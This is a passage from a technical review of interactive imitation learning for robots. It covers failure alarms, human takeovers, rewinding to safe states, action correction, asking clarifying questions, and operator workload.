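| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

LazyDAgger uses differences between the policy and the expert, while RND-DAgger uses random network distillation. Both used their original rules for setting thresholds, so tuning them for this robot might have narrowed the gap.

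After two rounds of corrections and retraining, the average results on seven real two-armed tasks were:

| Training data | Success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more complete demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Corrections, with the operator choosing when to switch | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Corrections, with AutoIntervene choosing when to switch | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

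These times include only the periods when the operator controlled the robot. An operator who chooses when to switch must also watch the rest of the rollout, so the actual saving in attention may be larger.

### What the policy learns from corrections

Each takeover produces a recording of what a person did in a state where the policy needed help. Tang and Zhi keep the recording if the rollout succeeds, then retrain the policy on a mix of two-thirds old data and one-third new data. They also recalculate the alarm thresholds, because the retrained policy produces different scores.

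People may hesitate or move abruptly as they take control of the robot, and this behaviour isn't worth copying. To reduce its effect, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains on a one-second action chunk only if the person controlled the robot for the whole second.

Even deliberate corrections may not improve on the policy. In a study in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. *Q-OIL* therefore recommends treating corrections as guidance rather than as the right answer.

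### Returning to an earlier state

A robot can sometimes recover without human help by going back to a point where the task was still on track. Rewind-IL, a system by Zheng and colleagues, prepares for this before the robot runs. It uses a vision-language model to pick safe restart points from the demonstrations, such as the moment just after a successful grasp, and stores the policy's internal values at those points.

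During a rollout, the system checks for matching values and saves the arm's position when it finds them. If two successive plans differ sharply, the system returns the arm to the most recent saved position, discards the old plan and tries again.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on six real tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each condition. In the disturbed rollouts, a person moved objects or reopened drawers until part of the task failed.

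| Version | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery system | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Rewind-IL with the alarm from FAIL-Detect | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL, but moving back only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

In the disturbed rollouts, where the arm restarted mattered more than which alarm was used. When the arm moved back only until the alarm cleared, it was still on the path that had led to the failure.

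Rewinding moves the arm back but doesn't restore the objects. It can help if a cup has slipped back onto the table, but not if the cup has smashed. The arm also needs a clear return path, which it had in these tests. The robot doesn't yet check that the scene is suitable before rewinding.

### Correcting the policy's course

A system can also change the next movement before the mistake happens. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) scores each moment by whether the target object is visible, recognisable and easy to grasp. A network then predicts the lowest score the rollout will reach after a given action.

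The system predicts the lowest future score, ignoring a small discount for later steps, so scores of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 give −0.2. It uses the lowest score because one bad moment can ruin the task even when the average is positive, as it is here. When the prediction falls below zero, the system makes a small change to the action in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. It repeats this up to ten times and stops the robot if the prediction is still negative.

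Ahmed and Begum collected about 500 training rollouts per task in a simulation built from photographs of the real scene, so failures caused no damage. On a real arm that picked up sweets and put them in a bowl, success rose from roughly 20–25% to 100%, with 50 rollouts per task. The baseline is approximate because 25% of 50 rollouts isn't a whole number.

These results apply when objects have moved by at most 5 centimetres and turned by at most 30 degrees, the range used in training. Beyond that range, the predictions become unreliable. Ahmed and Begum also tried correcting actions by averaging five copies of the policy, but this made the actions less safe because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action.

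### Acting, asking a question or requesting a correction

Sometimes the robot can do the task but doesn't know what the person wants, for example when someone says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins. A short answer would tell the robot which bin to use, so the person wouldn't need to take over the arm.

The system built by Yuan and colleagues samples ten plans and uses a world model to predict their results. A vision-language model describes each result and estimates which one matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as another option. A conformal threshold then determines which options remain plausible:

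- If only one plan remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks a question.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot requests a physical correction, which also provides training data.

This reduced the average share of each rollout that required human intervention:

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
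| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Each question counted as a single step, however long the person took to answer, so the figures may understate the time people spent helping.

When instructions were ambiguous, asking questions raised success by 15 percentage points over a similar system that did not ask. Retraining on the corrections added another 15 points on the two real tasks. With 20 rollouts per condition, each gain amounts to only three more successful rollouts. The system checks its plans two or three times per task, so it could miss a slip between checks.

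### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a theoretical answer to when an imitator should ask for help. Their imitator keeps a list of models of how the demonstrator might behave and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it considers only the models that remain plausible:

P(imitator takes action a) = lowest probability that any plausible model gives to a

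P(imitator asks) = 1 − sum of these probabilities over all actions

With two plausible models, the rule works like this:

| Situation | Model A | Model B | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the way | Left 0.5, right 0.5 | Left 0.5, right 0.5 | 0 |
| Partial disagreement | Left 0.9, right 0.1 | Left 0.6, right 0.4 | 1 − (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.3 |
| Moved cup | Old spot 1 | New spot 1 | 1 |

The chance of asking therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty, not variety in the demonstrator's own choices.

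A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more likely models. If the true model starts with probability w, the chance that it always stays plausible is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this chance is at least 99%.

As long as the true model stays on the list, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it, so it won't push a cup off the table if the demonstrator never would.

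Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests become rare over time. If q is the chance of asking at a given step, then:

expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

If q stayed above 0.1 forever, every step would add at least 0.001 and the sum would grow without limit, so q must eventually fall. They also prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that the demonstrator would make unlikely. Unlike most earlier theory, these results don't assume that the world resets after a mistake, which matters because a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking the only glass it has.

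In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. It asked on roughly 4% of the approximately 12,000 steps that required a restaurant recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantees are much weaker than this result suggests. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the formula would allow the imitator to ask ten times a second for about 150 billion years. The limit on unlikely events would be useful only for events that the demonstrator had less than a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of causing.

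The assumptions are also hard to meet on a robot:

- The true model of the demonstrator must be on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.
- The demonstrator's choices must depend only on the history that the imitator also has. A person who secretly knows which drawer holds the cup breaks this assumption, and the imitator might then open one without asking.
- There must be a limited number of possible actions, whereas joint positions and steering angles are continuous.
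- The demonstrator must always be available to act immediately.

### Late help and busy operators

Operators can be slow to respond, and drivers' takeover times vary widely. In Zhao and colleagues' cable task, when the expert took over late, they had to realign the connector and try again. An earlier alarm can help, but too many alarms may leave the operator with no time for real failures.

Suppose one person looks after ten robots that each complete one rollout a minute, and dismissing a false alarm takes 10 seconds. If 90% of rollouts cause a false alarm, as with RND-DAgger on the ordinary box task, dismissing the alarms would take 90 seconds for every minute the robots run. At a 5% rate, it would take 5 seconds.

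Answering real requests also takes the operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with a single robot that one operator helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. At the higher figure, if the robots need help independently, roughly a quarter of requests would come while another robot also needs help.

*HELP* (2026) has two people supervise twelve robots. One works on the floor, watching the robots and resetting their tasks, while the other takes control remotely. Either the floor worker or a predictive model can send a takeover request, and the system shows the remote operator the right camera view.

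Retraining on corrections can reduce the human operators' workload over time. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that combines failure detection with rewinding, needed more human help at first than Sirius, an earlier system, but after two rounds of retraining its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.
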